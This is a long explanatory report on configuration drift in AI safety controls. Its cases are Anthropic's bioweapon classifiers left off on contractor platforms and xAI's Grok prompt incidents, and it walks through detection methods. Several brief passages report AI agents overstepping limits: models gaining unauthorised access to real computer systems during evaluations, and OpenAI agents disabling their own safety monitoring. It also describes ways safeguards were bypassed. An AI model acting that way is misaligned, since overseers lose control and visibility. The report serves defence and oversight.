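Careful entries, tests and signatures protect only the surfaces the baseline covers. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its blocking biological classifiers, which stop requests for help with biological weapons, had not run on its human-feedback platforms for eleven months. Workers from outside vendors use these platforms to converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the case in detail.

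Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms, because the traffic carried a flag meant only for internal use. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of only rating fixed answers. The vendors vetted them, and Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It says such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors before April 2026.

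The same flag turned off logging of the classifiers' findings. Traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", so investigators could find it only by going back to the raw transcripts. The count of biological alerts from the platforms would have been zero, just as it would have been if there had been no harmful requests.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have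 been put to either harmless or harmful use.

This is fairly good evidence that the gap did little damage, but the red-teaming transcripts are a weak point. Anthropic identified a red-teaming job as a likely way in for an attacker, who would then have had a ready excuse for asking dangerous questions. Staff read fewer than a tenth of the 378 transcripts. If 20 had been concerning, a random selection of 30 would have missed all of them about 18% of the time. The review also depended on Sonnet 5 detecting harmful messages, since nobody could read 133 million exchanges. Even if staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, misuse in up to 0.1% of the total, or 133,000 exchanges, would have remained plausible.

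Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects serious help with a biological weapon to take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi disputes that expectation in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), arguing that an attacker who has solved every problem except one might need only a single answer. If so, it is less reassuring that the conversations were short, and Anthropic's conclusion depends mainly on the transcript review.

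Anthropic also corrected its earlier assessment. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", citing protections that included real-time classifiers and manual vetting of users exempt from them. The gap was open at the time, and tens of thousands of people whom Anthropic had not vetted were exempt in practice. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its rating for February to low. It also concluded that other such gaps were more likely than it had thought.

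### Finding surfaces that the baseline omits

A routine comparison could not have found this gap if the baseline omitted the human-feedback platforms, as February's risk assessment did. Comparison software checks only the surfaces listed in the baseline, reporting any setting that differs from its approved value. A search for recent changes would not have found the gap either, because the classifiers had been inactive on the platforms since Anthropic introduced them.

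The remedy is to build the list of surfaces from traffic. Suppose that 6,000 of the medical assistant's daily requests come from a website where contractors rate its answers, and that the people who wrote the baseline didn't know about it. Counts taken at the model's own servers could show the following:

| Surface | In the baseline? | Requests reaching the model each day | Requests with a classifier score |
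|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Yes | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Website | Yes | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Clinic API | Yes | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Staff tool | Yes | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Answer-rating site | No | 6,000 | 0 |

A comparison with the baseline would find all four listed surfaces correct and report full compliance. The traffic count reveals the fifth surface because it matches no entry and its requests have no scores. If left alone for eleven months, the site would send about two million requests past the filter.

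To build such an inventory, the company starts with request records collected as close to the model as possible, since requests that bypass the gateway won't appear in the gateway's records. It groups the requests by access key, sending system, model and any flags they carry. It then matches each group to a baseline entry and assigns an owner to any group that has no entry. Grouping by flag matters because an exemption can affect only part of a listed surface. If 1% of the phone app's requests carried a "skip classifier" flag, the app's total would look normal, but 7,000 requests a day would have no score.

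The counts must come from records that the flag can't switch off. The supplier's bill is a useful check because it covers every call, including those the company failed to log. At Anthropic, the flag stopped the logging of alerts, but the transcripts survived. Comparing the number of stored exchanges with the number of classifier scores each day would probably have exposed the gap within days, provided Anthropic also recorded scores for harmless messages.

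Counting requests takes much less work than reading them, so an operator can count every request even if it reviews only a sample. According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitors sample some internal API traffic at a rate of 0.2%. At that rate, a platform with 400,000 exchanges a day would add about 800 to the daily sample, enough for anyone who sorted the sample by source to notice the platform. A forgotten tool with 50 requests a day would appear about once every ten days.

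A software inventory is a weaker substitute for traffic counts. The inventory control in SP 800-53, CM-8, covers a system's components, so the list might include the answer-rating site without showing that its requests skip the classifier. Traffic counts can't reveal a route that nobody has used yet, such as a backup region that receives requests only during an outage, so the company should also review its access keys and routing rules for unused routes.

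### Rules that must always hold

A baseline can protect surfaces that don't exist yet if it contains rules as well as fixed values. A value such as "The threshold on the website is 0.70" covers only the place it names, and an inventory finds unprotected surfaces only after people have started using them. A rule that must always hold, which computer scientists call an invariant, can cover every request. For example, "No external user reaches the model without the classifier" applies even to requests from a site that a contractor sets up next month.

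The company still needs both rules and values. A threshold of 0.99 would satisfy the rule that the classifier must run on every request, but the classifier would stop almost nothing. Values are also easier to check, since software can compare two numbers but may need records from several systems to establish whether a rule was followed.

A rule's wording determines whether it works. If the gateway uses an "internal" flag to decide who is external, traffic from 50,000 outside contractors with that flag would satisfy the rule. The rule must define "external" by something independent of the setting it checks, such as whether the sender's account is in the company's staff directory. A more precise rule would be: "If the sender is not on the current staff list, the classifier must score the request and be able to block it, whatever flags the request carries."

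Another rule, suggested by the Anthropic case, is that no single setting may switch off both a protection and the record of what that protection would have done. If the flag had disabled only the blocking, the alerts would still have reached reviewers. Under this rule, messages from the medical assistant's exempt toxicology services are still scored and logged at 0.70, even though nothing below 0.85 is blocked.

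Access rules should also cover models that the company adds later. The Next Web reports that in a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The stolen key could have done less if a rule had kept each new model from accepting requests from a surface until someone had confirmed its classifiers there.

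A rule is most reliable when software enforces it at a point that every request must pass. The medical assistant's model server could reject any request that lacks a fresh, signed result from the classifier. A new website that skipped the classifier would fail on its first request, and its developers would have to fix it before launch. Without such a point, the company has to rely on staff to follow the rule and has to check its records for violations.

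Anthropic adopted a similar approach for security tests after some of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in 2026. The models were running in an outside evaluator's test environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. It now asks evaluators to block internet access by default and to verify the configuration before every evaluation. It is also building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

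### Ranges, tiers and exceptions

Strict baselines can block legitimate work and slow repairs. A toxicologist needs to discuss lethal doses, and a tester looking for weaknesses in the model needs to see its unfiltered answers. If the only approved configuration is the public one, these people can't do their jobs, and they have a reason to find an unofficial way around it.

Tiers provide an official way to grant exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic added plans for tiered access to the safety commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Under these plans, staff would assess a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work before adjusting its safeguards, so the vetting would partly compensate for the weaker filter. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes checking an exempt user's organisation for legitimacy, policy compliance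 and information security. The medical assistant could have separate tiers for the public, verified clinicians and testers, each with its own tested configuration, which would be much easier to review than 200 individual exceptions.

Slow approval is a more serious problem when the strict setting is itself the fault. Suppose a classifier update starts blocking 5% of harmless questions, about 50,000 a day. If approving a repair takes four hours, the classifier wrongly blocks more than 8,000 questions in the meantime. The permitted range doesn't help here because it only allows staff to tighten the filter. But the company can complete the safety review and approve the previous configuration as a replacement in advance, so that an on-call engineer can restore it in minutes. For faults that no approved configuration can fix, the baseline needs a procedure for short emergency exceptions.

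A company without strict controls may still have to stop other work later to add them. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, it redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. That effort went far beyond configuration, so it doesn't show how much work a baseline would have required or saved.

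Every tier and exception is also another setting that someone can apply to the wrong people. The flag behind Anthropic's gap had a legitimate internal purpose, but it damaged the company's safeguards because it applied too widely. An exemption should therefore be tied to verified accounts instead of a whole platform, and should have a traffic limit based on expected use. If the toxicology services normally send 20,000 requests a day and the exemption starts covering 400,000, the gateway can apply the public threshold to the excess until the owner explains the increase.

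## What counts as drift

An operator can check the live service for drift by comparing it with a written baseline. An engineer can't tell whether a threshold of 0.85 is right without looking up the approved value for that surface on that day in the baseline.

Let A be the set of values that the baseline approves for one setting, on one surface, at one time, including any permitted range and any exception still in force. Let v be the setting's running or effective value. The setting has drifted if A exists and v lies outside it. On the medical assistant's phone app, A runs from 0.60 to 0.70, so an on-call engineer who moves the threshold to 0.65 causes no drift. For the toxicology services, A includes 0.85 until their exception ends on 31 January 2027. If the software fails to restore 0.70 that night, the unchanged value of 0.85 counts as drift from 1 February.

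Drift can also begin when the baseline changes. If the head of clinical safety lowers the approved maximum to 0.65, every server still at 0.70 is in drift from that moment. These differences usually last only until the new value reaches every server, so each baseline change can include a start time and a short period for servers to update.

A threshold of 0.50 would also be drift, even though it is stricter than the baseline, because it would turn away harmless users whom the company had decided to serve. Comparison software should report whether a setting is looser or stricter than the baseline, since a loosened filter is usually more urgent.

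The definition of drift doesn't depend on who changed the value or whether anyone approved the change. A change made without valid approval is unauthorised, but it doesn't necessarily cause drift. For example, an engineer who resets a server's setting from 0.85 to the approved 0.70 without permission removes drift. An approved update that reaches only some of the servers leaves drift on the others, even if everyone followed the rules.

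### Faults that look like drift

Several different faults can have the same symptom. Suppose the harmful requests that get past the medical assistant's classifier rise from 50 a day to 200. Any of the following could explain it:

| Fault | What happened | Does the live value match the baseline? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration drift | The servers hold 0.85, and the baseline requires 0.70 | No | Restore 0.70 |
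| Bad baseline | The company approved 0.85 | Yes | Approve a stricter value |
| Coverage gap | A website missing from the baseline sends 150 harmful requests a day past the filter | The baseline has no entry to match | Add the website and filter it |
| Software bug | The code skips the classifier for some long messages | Yes | Repair the code |
| Data drift | Harmful requests rise from 1,000 a day to 4,000 | Yes | Block the senders or tighten the filter |
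| Model drift | New slang cuts the classifier's catch rate from 95% to 80% | Yes | Retrain or replace the classifier |

Restoring the baseline fixes only the first of these faults. If the baseline is bad, restoring it can do harm. For example, software that automatically enforces an approved value of 0.85 would undo an engineer's attempt to tighten the filter to 0.70.

In machine learning, data drift is a change in what people send to a model, and model drift is a change in how well the model performs under the same settings. They often occur together. New slang, for example, changes the requests and also makes a classifier less accurate. Neither kind of drift requires a change to the configuration.

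A supplier's update is harder to classify because whether it counts as configuration drift depends on the baseline entry. Suppliers might, for example, replace classifier 3.2 with 3.3, after which the catch rate falls. This is drift if the entry requires version 3.2, because the service no longer matches it. If the entry is set to "latest", the service still matches, and the fault is that the entry accepts any new version.

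A bug can also cause drift if it makes the service use an unapproved value. The caching fault in Claude Code was a bug that didn't cause drift. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by checking which value the service used for an affected request. If it used the approved 0.70 and the code then mishandled the result, restoring settings won't help.

### Four difficult cases

A service can behave differently even when all its configuration files match the baseline. The running or effective values may differ from the files, or the cause may be unrelated to settings.

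For example, security researchers found that Grok Build, a programming assistant from Elon Musk's AI company xAI (now SpaceXAI), was uploading users' entire code repositories to xAI's cloud storage, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese news report *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026). In one test, the model needed only 192 kilobytes of a 12-gigabyte repository, but the program uploaded 5.10 gigabytes. The uploads continued even when the user had turned off the setting "improve the model". xAI then stopped them with a switch on its servers, and repeated tests found no further uploads.

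The users' own setting could have stayed the same before and after that fix. A company whose baseline included only "improve the model: off" would have found a match throughout, because its baseline had a coverage gap: that setting didn't control uploads. If the baseline had also included "upload of whole repositories: off", the effective value would have differed from it until xAI switched uploads off. The company would still depend on xAI to keep them off.

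Conversely, a file can differ from the baseline without affecting users. Suppose a typo changes the medical assistant's stored threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. If the servers read the file only when they start, they still hold 0.70 and nothing has drifted yet. The next restart will load 0.90, perhaps weeks later during an unrelated repair, when staff may look for the cause in the wrong place. If the servers have already loaded 0.90 but a company-wide limit of 0.70 overrides it, the running value has drifted but the effective value hasn't. Only that limit then protects users. Staff should correct the file in both situations, but neither requires an overnight response.

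A live setting can also drift while matching the baseline file, if someone has edited that file without approval. Suppose an engineer raises the live threshold to 0.85 and writes 0.85 into the baseline file. Comparison software finds no difference, but the live value has drifted because the last approved version is still the baseline. Software can detect this only if it uses a signed copy that the engineer can't alter. If the engineer instead persuades the approver to sign 0.85 on weak evidence, the live value matches a validly signed baseline. The fault is then a bad baseline rather than drift, and staff would have to review the evidence or test the filter to find it.

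Finally, twenty approved changes may add up to a state that nobody would have approved in one step. If the company raises the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 in twenty steps of 0.0075, misses rise from 50 a day to 200. Assuming an even rise, each step adds 7.5 misses a day, so a reviewer who tolerates up to 15 extra daily misses from any one change would approve all twenty. Each approval also updates the baseline, so the service never drifts from it.

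Reviewers can catch this case without changing the definition of drift if they also compare each proposal with a fixed reference, such as the last complete configuration to pass a full safety review. Measured from that reference, the first two steps would use up the allowance of 15 extra misses, and the third would need another full review. Widening the definition to include every difference from the first approved baseline would be less useful, because every deliberate improvement would then count as drift, and correcting it would mean restoring an old configuration with its old faults.

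### How drift starts

Drift can begin in ordinary work, often with a temporary fix. Suppose a faulty classifier update blocks thousands of harmless questions one night, and an engineer raises the website's threshold to 0.85 under a short emergency exception. The supplier repairs the update by morning. If nobody lowers the threshold when the exception ends, the website will miss 40 harmful requests a day instead of 10. Longer exceptions, such as the one for the toxicology services, can also outlast their approval.

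Partial rollouts are harder to notice because most servers have the correct setting. If the company tightens the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 and the change reaches 36 of 40 servers, the other four still apply the old threshold to a tenth of the traffic. The service then misses 65 harmful requests a day instead of 50. Even if staff could count every miss, the daily total would typically vary by about seven in either direction by chance, so one day's count might not look unusual.

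Old code is another cause of drift. Programs accumulate instructions and flags that nobody uses, and a later update may reactivate them. The engineer who writes the update may not know they exist, and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines won't see them.

A supplier's update, such as an AWS update to the models behind Bedrock's filters, counts as drift only if the baseline includes the item that changed. If the supplier publishes no version number, the customer has no version to compare with the baseline and can detect the change only by observing the service's behaviour.

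Employees may change a setting without approval because they think it will help, they want to do damage, or the approval process is slow. An attacker who has stolen an employee's account can make the same change. All these cases count as drift because the resulting value may be identical, but the response should differ. Restoring the setting may be enough after an honest mistake, but an attacker who still controls the account can change it again.

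Software agents with permission to edit configuration can also cause drift while doing their assigned tasks. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An operator can reduce this risk by letting agents propose changes to safety-critical settings but requiring a person to approve and apply them.

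### xAI's three incidents in 2025

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies publicly to posts on the social network X. In 2025 the company blamed three episodes of bad answers on changes to Grok's instructions or to the code that assembled them. xAI hasn't described a formal baseline, so the classifications here treat the last prompt it had approved as the baseline.

In February, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" was added to Grok's system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change, believing it would help, without asking anyone at the company to confirm it. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that X users could read the prompt and pointed out the line. Babuschkin said xAI then reversed the change immediately. The time of the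 original edit isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how long the instruction was in place.

An insider caused this drift, and the approval process failed to prevent it. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, since users could see the prompts. That openness helped people find the line, but only after it had affected answers. A software-enforced rule requiring a second person's approval would have stopped the edit before it reached anyone.

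The second incident began on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The bot began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives examples of such replies to questions about a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

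xAI gave no time for the reversal. The replies continued "for a few hours" that Wednesday, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). They appeared to have stopped by Thursday, as Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports. By the time xAI issued its statement on Thursday night, it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The exposure therefore lasted at least a few hours and less than two days.

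The May incident is the clearest case of an unauthorised change, because xAI acknowledged that someone had circumvented its existing code review for prompts. Review was required, but an employee could still change the live prompt without it. xAI didn't name the person, explain the motive or say how the edit avoided review. Grok gave users an account of the change, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* rightly warns against relying on it, since chatbots can invent such details.

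xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. It would add checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to respond around the clock to bad answers that automated systems missed.

The third incident began less than eight weeks later. The bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and US lawmakers later wrote that it had repeated an antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour. xAI attributed the incident to an update of code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the request reaches the model. The update took effect on 7 July at about 11 p.m. Pacific time and added old instructions to those the bot received. The website *Groks instructies* reposted xAI's statement in full, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes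 for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of it.

To find the cause, xAI removed and varied parts of the bot's instructions and watched how its answers changed. It blamed three lines: a statement that the bot was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of a post, and an instruction to reply like a human. Together they led the bot to match the views of hostile posts when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

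xAI first noticed bad responses on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. Since the morning ended at noon, at least three hours passed between the first observation and the shutdown. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) supports the timing, reporting that text replies appeared to stop that Tuesday afternoon. The bot still generated images for a while. xAI later deleted the added instructions, rewrote the surrounding system and tested the bot on simulations of the posts that had triggered the bad replies.

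If xAI's explanation is correct, this was drift caused by old code. The approved prompt may have been unchanged, but the effective prompt contained instructions that xAI had retired. xAI didn't describe the update as unauthorised in its statement. Staff may have approved the code without checking the complete prompt it would produce, in which case the review was inadequate rather than bypassed.

Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about offending people wasn't in the history of xAI's published prompts. That fits the claim that the text came from elsewhere in the code. It also means someone checking the published file would not have seen everything the bot received.

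A bad baseline may also have contributed. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI itself had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI's explanation doesn't mention this line. The old instructions may have caused the harm alone or only in combination with the new line, and xAI hasn't published the test results that could show which. If the combination was responsible, deleting the old instructions would have ended the drift but left a risky line in the baseline.

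### Whether xAI kept its promises

The best evidence concerns xAI's promise to publish its prompts, and it suggests that the company kept that promise for some months. On 15 July 2025, xAI changed Grok's prompts after another fault and shared the changes on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded at the time. In November, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, but found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

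Updates then seem to have become rare. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed no change to the prompt collection since 2 September. In May 2026, the *grok-prompts* page on SourcePulse, an index of code collections, listed the last change as six months old. The collection could still have been accurate if xAI had not changed any of those prompts, but the company kept developing Grok. It released a new flagship model in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). By spring 2026, Willison (2026) was describing Anthropic as the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its user-facing chat systems.

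xAI did release the code of Grok Build, including its system prompts, in July 2026. But Grok Build is a different product from the chatbot, and the release doesn't show which prompts the bot on X now receives. In 2025, Willison suggested that xAI update its public collection of prompts automatically whenever it deployed a new one. Automatic updates would have prevented a forgotten upload, but they would have revealed the July fault only if xAI published the complete prompt after all its code had run.

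Much less is known about the checks on employees. In a letter dated 21 July 2025, members of both houses of Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May and requested an answer by 11 August (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI's later safety frameworks don't answer the question. The December 2025 version (xAI, 2025) lists information the company may publish, such as benchmark results and staff surveys, but the list doesn't include system prompts. The June 2026 version (xAI, 2026) lists system prompts as a safeguard and insiders as a threat, and it describes limits on staff access, but it doesn't say that a second person must review a change to a prompt.

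xAI may have had those checks in place before the July fault, since they were meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and the July instructions arrived through other code. The fault raises more doubt about the round-the-clock team, because the update went live at 11 p.m. and xAI reports noticing bad responses only the next morning. But xAI doesn't say in its statement when the first bad reply appeared or whether the team was already working, so the delay in noticing could have been much shorter than a night.

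## Detecting drift by reading the settings

The most direct way to find drift is to read each setting from the live service and compare it with the baseline. In xAI's July 2025 incident, a program could have compared the bot's complete prompt with an approved copy every hour. It would have reported the old instructions within an hour of the update, even if nobody had received a bad answer. The program would have needed to read the prompt after all of xAI's code had run.

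### The comparison loop

The medical assistant runs on 40 servers, each with its own copy of the settings in memory. At the start of each run, a checking program fetches the current baseline and verifies its signature. If the signature is invalid, the program alerts staff and stops, because a match with a forged baseline would not show that the settings are correct. Johnson and colleagues also recommend integrity checks on the baseline.

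The program then reads the loaded values from every replica (an identical copy of the server), because a sample could miss the drift. If 4 of the 40 servers still hold an old threshold, a random sample of five servers will miss all four 57% of the time. The program should get its list of servers from the platform that starts them, since a hand-written list might omit a recently added server.

Next, the program converts both sets of values to a standard form, so that "0.7" and "0.70" count as equal. Skipping this step can cause false reports of drift. Argo CD compares a Kubernetes system with version-controlled files, and its *Diffing Customization* describes false reports when one side writes a processor limit as "100m" and the other as "0.1", which both mean a tenth of a processor. Other false reports arise because software reorders a list or generates a new random value each time.

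Too much tidying can hide real changes. The program can sort the medical assistant's two permitted tools because their order doesn't matter. It should not reorder the sentences in a system prompt, since that may affect the model's answers. Argo CD also lets an operator ignore chosen fields, or every field that a particular piece of software manages. The broader kind of rule would hide that software's unsafe edits along with its harmless ones. The ignore rules are therefore safety-critical settings and need their own baseline entries.

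The program can now compare the values and classify each result. For the threshold on the medical assistant's website, where the approved range is 0.60 to 0.70, the results could be:

| Value read from a server | Classification |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | Within the approved range |
| 0.85 | Drift, looser than the baseline |
| 0.50 | Drift, stricter than the baseline |
| No threshold in the loaded settings | Missing: find out which default applies |
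| 0.70, plus an unknown flag called "skip classifier" | Possible coverage gap |
| No reply after a second attempt | Unknown: investigate as a fault |

AWS Config, a service that checks settings in AWS accounts, has similar results: "compliant", "non-compliant", "error" for a rule with an invalid parameter, and "not applicable" for resources outside a rule's scope. An operator who counts only the non-compliant results would overlook a rule that has stopped working. A long list of "not applicable" results is also worth checking, because a rule with the wrong scope would produce one.

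Software can't reliably tell whether an edited prompt is looser or stricter than the approved one, so for text, the program should show the changed lines to a person.

Finally, the program records the time, the baseline version, the number of servers it read, and the expected and observed values for each difference. It should also record runs that find no differences. If every server was correct at 2 p.m. and one held 0.85 at 3 p.m., investigators know the drift began within that hour and can limit their review to the requests that server handled after 2 p.m.

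The same loop can compare test systems with the live service. AWS recommends taking regular snapshots of the development, staging and production settings and investigating any difference that no approved change explains. If the medical assistant passed its safety tests on a staging system with a stricter prompt than the live service uses, the results wouldn't apply to what users receive.

### Hashes and Tripwire

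The checking program can compare numbers directly, but a system prompt may run to several pages and a classifier's files to several gigabytes. For these, the program can compare fingerprints, like the ones that approvers sign. A cryptographic hash function computes a fingerprint of fixed length from a file of any size. The common function SHA-256 produces a fingerprint 64 characters long. Each server can send the fingerprint of its prompt, and the program needs to fetch the full text only when the fingerprints differ.

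Tripwire made this method popular. Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released the program in November 1992, after repeated break-ins over the internet had left administrators struggling to find all the "backdoors" that intruders had installed. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) explains that an administrator first runs the program on a clean machine to build a database of each file's fingerprint, owner, size and other details. Later runs recalculate these details and report any changed, added or deleted files. *File Integrity Monitoring*, from the card industry's standards council (PCI SSC), uses that name for software that does the same job today.

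A fingerprint is useful only if an attacker can't make an altered file with the same one. Kim and Spafford estimated that a workstation of the time could match a login program's 16-bit checksum in 0.42 seconds and its 32-bit checksum in four hours. Longer fingerprints also make accidental matches rarer. For n different files and a well-mixed fingerprint of b bits, the expected number of matching pairs is about n²/2^(b+1). Kim and Spafford tested 254,686 files, so the formula predicts about eight matches at 32 bits and practically none at 128. They counted five with a 32-bit function and none with any of three 128-bit functions. One of those three was MD5, and researchers have since found ways to construct pairs of files that share an MD5 fingerprint, so an operator should use a newer function such as SHA-256.

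A changed hash shows that a file is different but not whether the difference matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the medical assistant's prompt and deleting its sentence about emergencies would each produce a new, unrelated hash. Similarly, early users of Tripwire traced the file changes it reported to intruders, to colleagues who had updated a machine without telling anyone and, in at least one case, to a faulty disk.

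Kim and Spafford also worried that long reports of harmless changes would hide the important ones, so they let administrators choose which details to check for each file. For a log file, Tripwire could ignore the contents, which change constantly, and still report a new owner. They preferred this to filtering a complete list of changes afterwards, because a general filter might remove something important. An AI operator can make the same choice by fingerprinting the prompt and each safety-critical setting separately, since a single fingerprint for the whole configuration would change even when someone only edited the app's colour scheme.

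Operators also need to keep the text from which each fingerprint was computed. Red Hat's drift tool showed the changed lines of text files but only a fingerprint and a time for binary files. With the changed lines of the medical assistant's prompt, a reviewer could see within seconds that the emergency sentence was missing.

### When to run the check

A periodic check runs at fixed intervals, while an event-triggered check runs when the system reports a change, so it can find drift within seconds or minutes. AWS Config supports both, and some of its rules use both.

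Operators of safety-critical settings should use both periodic checks and checks triggered by changes, because the triggered checks miss some drift. When an exception expires but its value stays in force, the setting has drifted without an edit to trigger a check. A notification can also get lost, and a change made in a supplier's console may never produce one. A periodic check finds these cases at its next run, if it can read the setting.

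A third approach is to reject a bad configuration before any server loads it. Kubernetes can do this with admission policies, which check each request to create or change something in the system. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives an example rule that rejects any program with more than five copies. If the medical assistant stored its threshold in Kubernetes, a rule could cap the threshold at 0.70. An engineer who tried to save 0.85 would get an error message, and the servers would keep the old value.

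Such a rule blocks bad values only if its own settings are right:

- An administrator must attach the rule to the live service. A rule attached only to test systems does nothing in production.
- Its action must be "Deny". "Warn" and "Audit" report the bad value but let it through.
- Its failure policy must be "Fail", the default, which rejects a request when the rule itself can't run. Under "Ignore", someone who typed "0,85" with a comma could get past the rule, because the software might fail to read the text as a number.
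- If the limit is in a separate file, the action for a missing file must be "Deny". Under "Allow", deleting the file makes every value pass.

Kubernetes treats badly written policies and evaluation errors as failures, so the failure policy applies to many ordinary mistakes. The checking program should read all four settings along with the threshold.

AWS Config's "proactive" mode evaluates proposed settings before deployment, but AWS notes that it doesn't stop anyone from deploying settings that fail. The operator's release software has to read the result and stop the deployment. The mode also wouldn't cover an AI filter, because AWS's list of supported resources for it contains only two types, both for networks.

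Checking settings before they load reduces the work of later checks but can't replace them. An admission policy checks only requests to Kubernetes, so it doesn't cover a prompt edited in a supplier's console or a feature flag in another system. It also doesn't reject a bad value that was already in place when the administrator added the rule.

Argo CD compares the approved files with the state of the live system, according to its *Automated Sync Policy*. By default, version 3.2.1 repeats this check every two to three minutes, according to that version's documentation. It can restore the approved files automatically, but only if the operator turns this on. However, its "live state" is what Kubernetes has stored. If the medical assistant's servers read their threshold only at startup, Argo CD could report a match at 0.70 while every server was still using 0.80.

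### Reading effective values from request logs

Asking the servers for their settings reveals the running values but not the effective ones, since a flag or an exemption can override a setting for some requests. The best place to read an effective value is the record of the request it governed. The medical assistant's gateway can write a short record for every request, with the configuration version, the classifier version, the threshold applied, the score and the action taken. The records for five requests from the phone app might look like this:

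| Configuration version | Threshold applied | Score | Action | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.70 | 0.22 | Pass | Correct |
| 57 | 0.90 | 0.75 | Pass | A flag overrode the threshold |
| 56 | 0.70 | 0.81 | Block | The server still runs the previous version |
| 57 | None | None | Pass | No classifier ran |
| 57 | 0.70 | 0.74 | Pass | The code ignored the threshold |

The code that makes the blocking decision must log the threshold it used. If another part of the program copies 0.70 from the settings file into every record, the log will show 0.70 even when a flag has raised the effective value to 0.90.

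The score provides a second check, because any message that scored 0.70 or more and still passed is evidence of a fault, whatever threshold the record gives. If the threshold rose to 0.85 across the whole service, about 1,650 more messages would pass each day (150 harmful and 1,500 harmless), or one about every 52 seconds on average. If the fault affected only 1% of traffic, the average wait for one would be nearly an hour and a half. Checking the recorded threshold is faster, because the first affected record would show the wrong value, and even at 1% of traffic that record would arrive within about nine seconds on average.

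A missing record must count as a fault, and the traffic counts that reveal unlisted surfaces can also reveal missing records. Suppose the model servers count 990,000 calls in a day, but the log contains matching records for only 989,400. Those records may all show the right threshold, but nobody knows what threshold, if any, applied to the other 600 calls. Whatever stopped the records may also have stopped the blocking, as on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. The checking program can allow a few minutes for late records and then report the gap, with the calls' surface and server.

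SECURITM's copy of version 4.0 of the payment card industry's standard similarly requires merchants to check payment pages "as received by the consumer browser" at least every seven days, or at a frequency based on their own risk analysis. Criminals sometimes steal card numbers by inserting code into a shop's payment page, and that code may come from another company's server. Checking only the files on the shop's server could miss changes that appear when the browser assembles the page, just as checking a prompt file could miss instructions that later code adds.

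Someone who loosens a filter may also try to alter the records. The card standard requires change detection on audit logs, so that editing an existing entry triggers an alert, according to WithPCI, a website that reproduces the standard. The medical assistant's gateway could send its records to storage that accepts new entries but blocks edits and deletions.

### Keeping the checker independent

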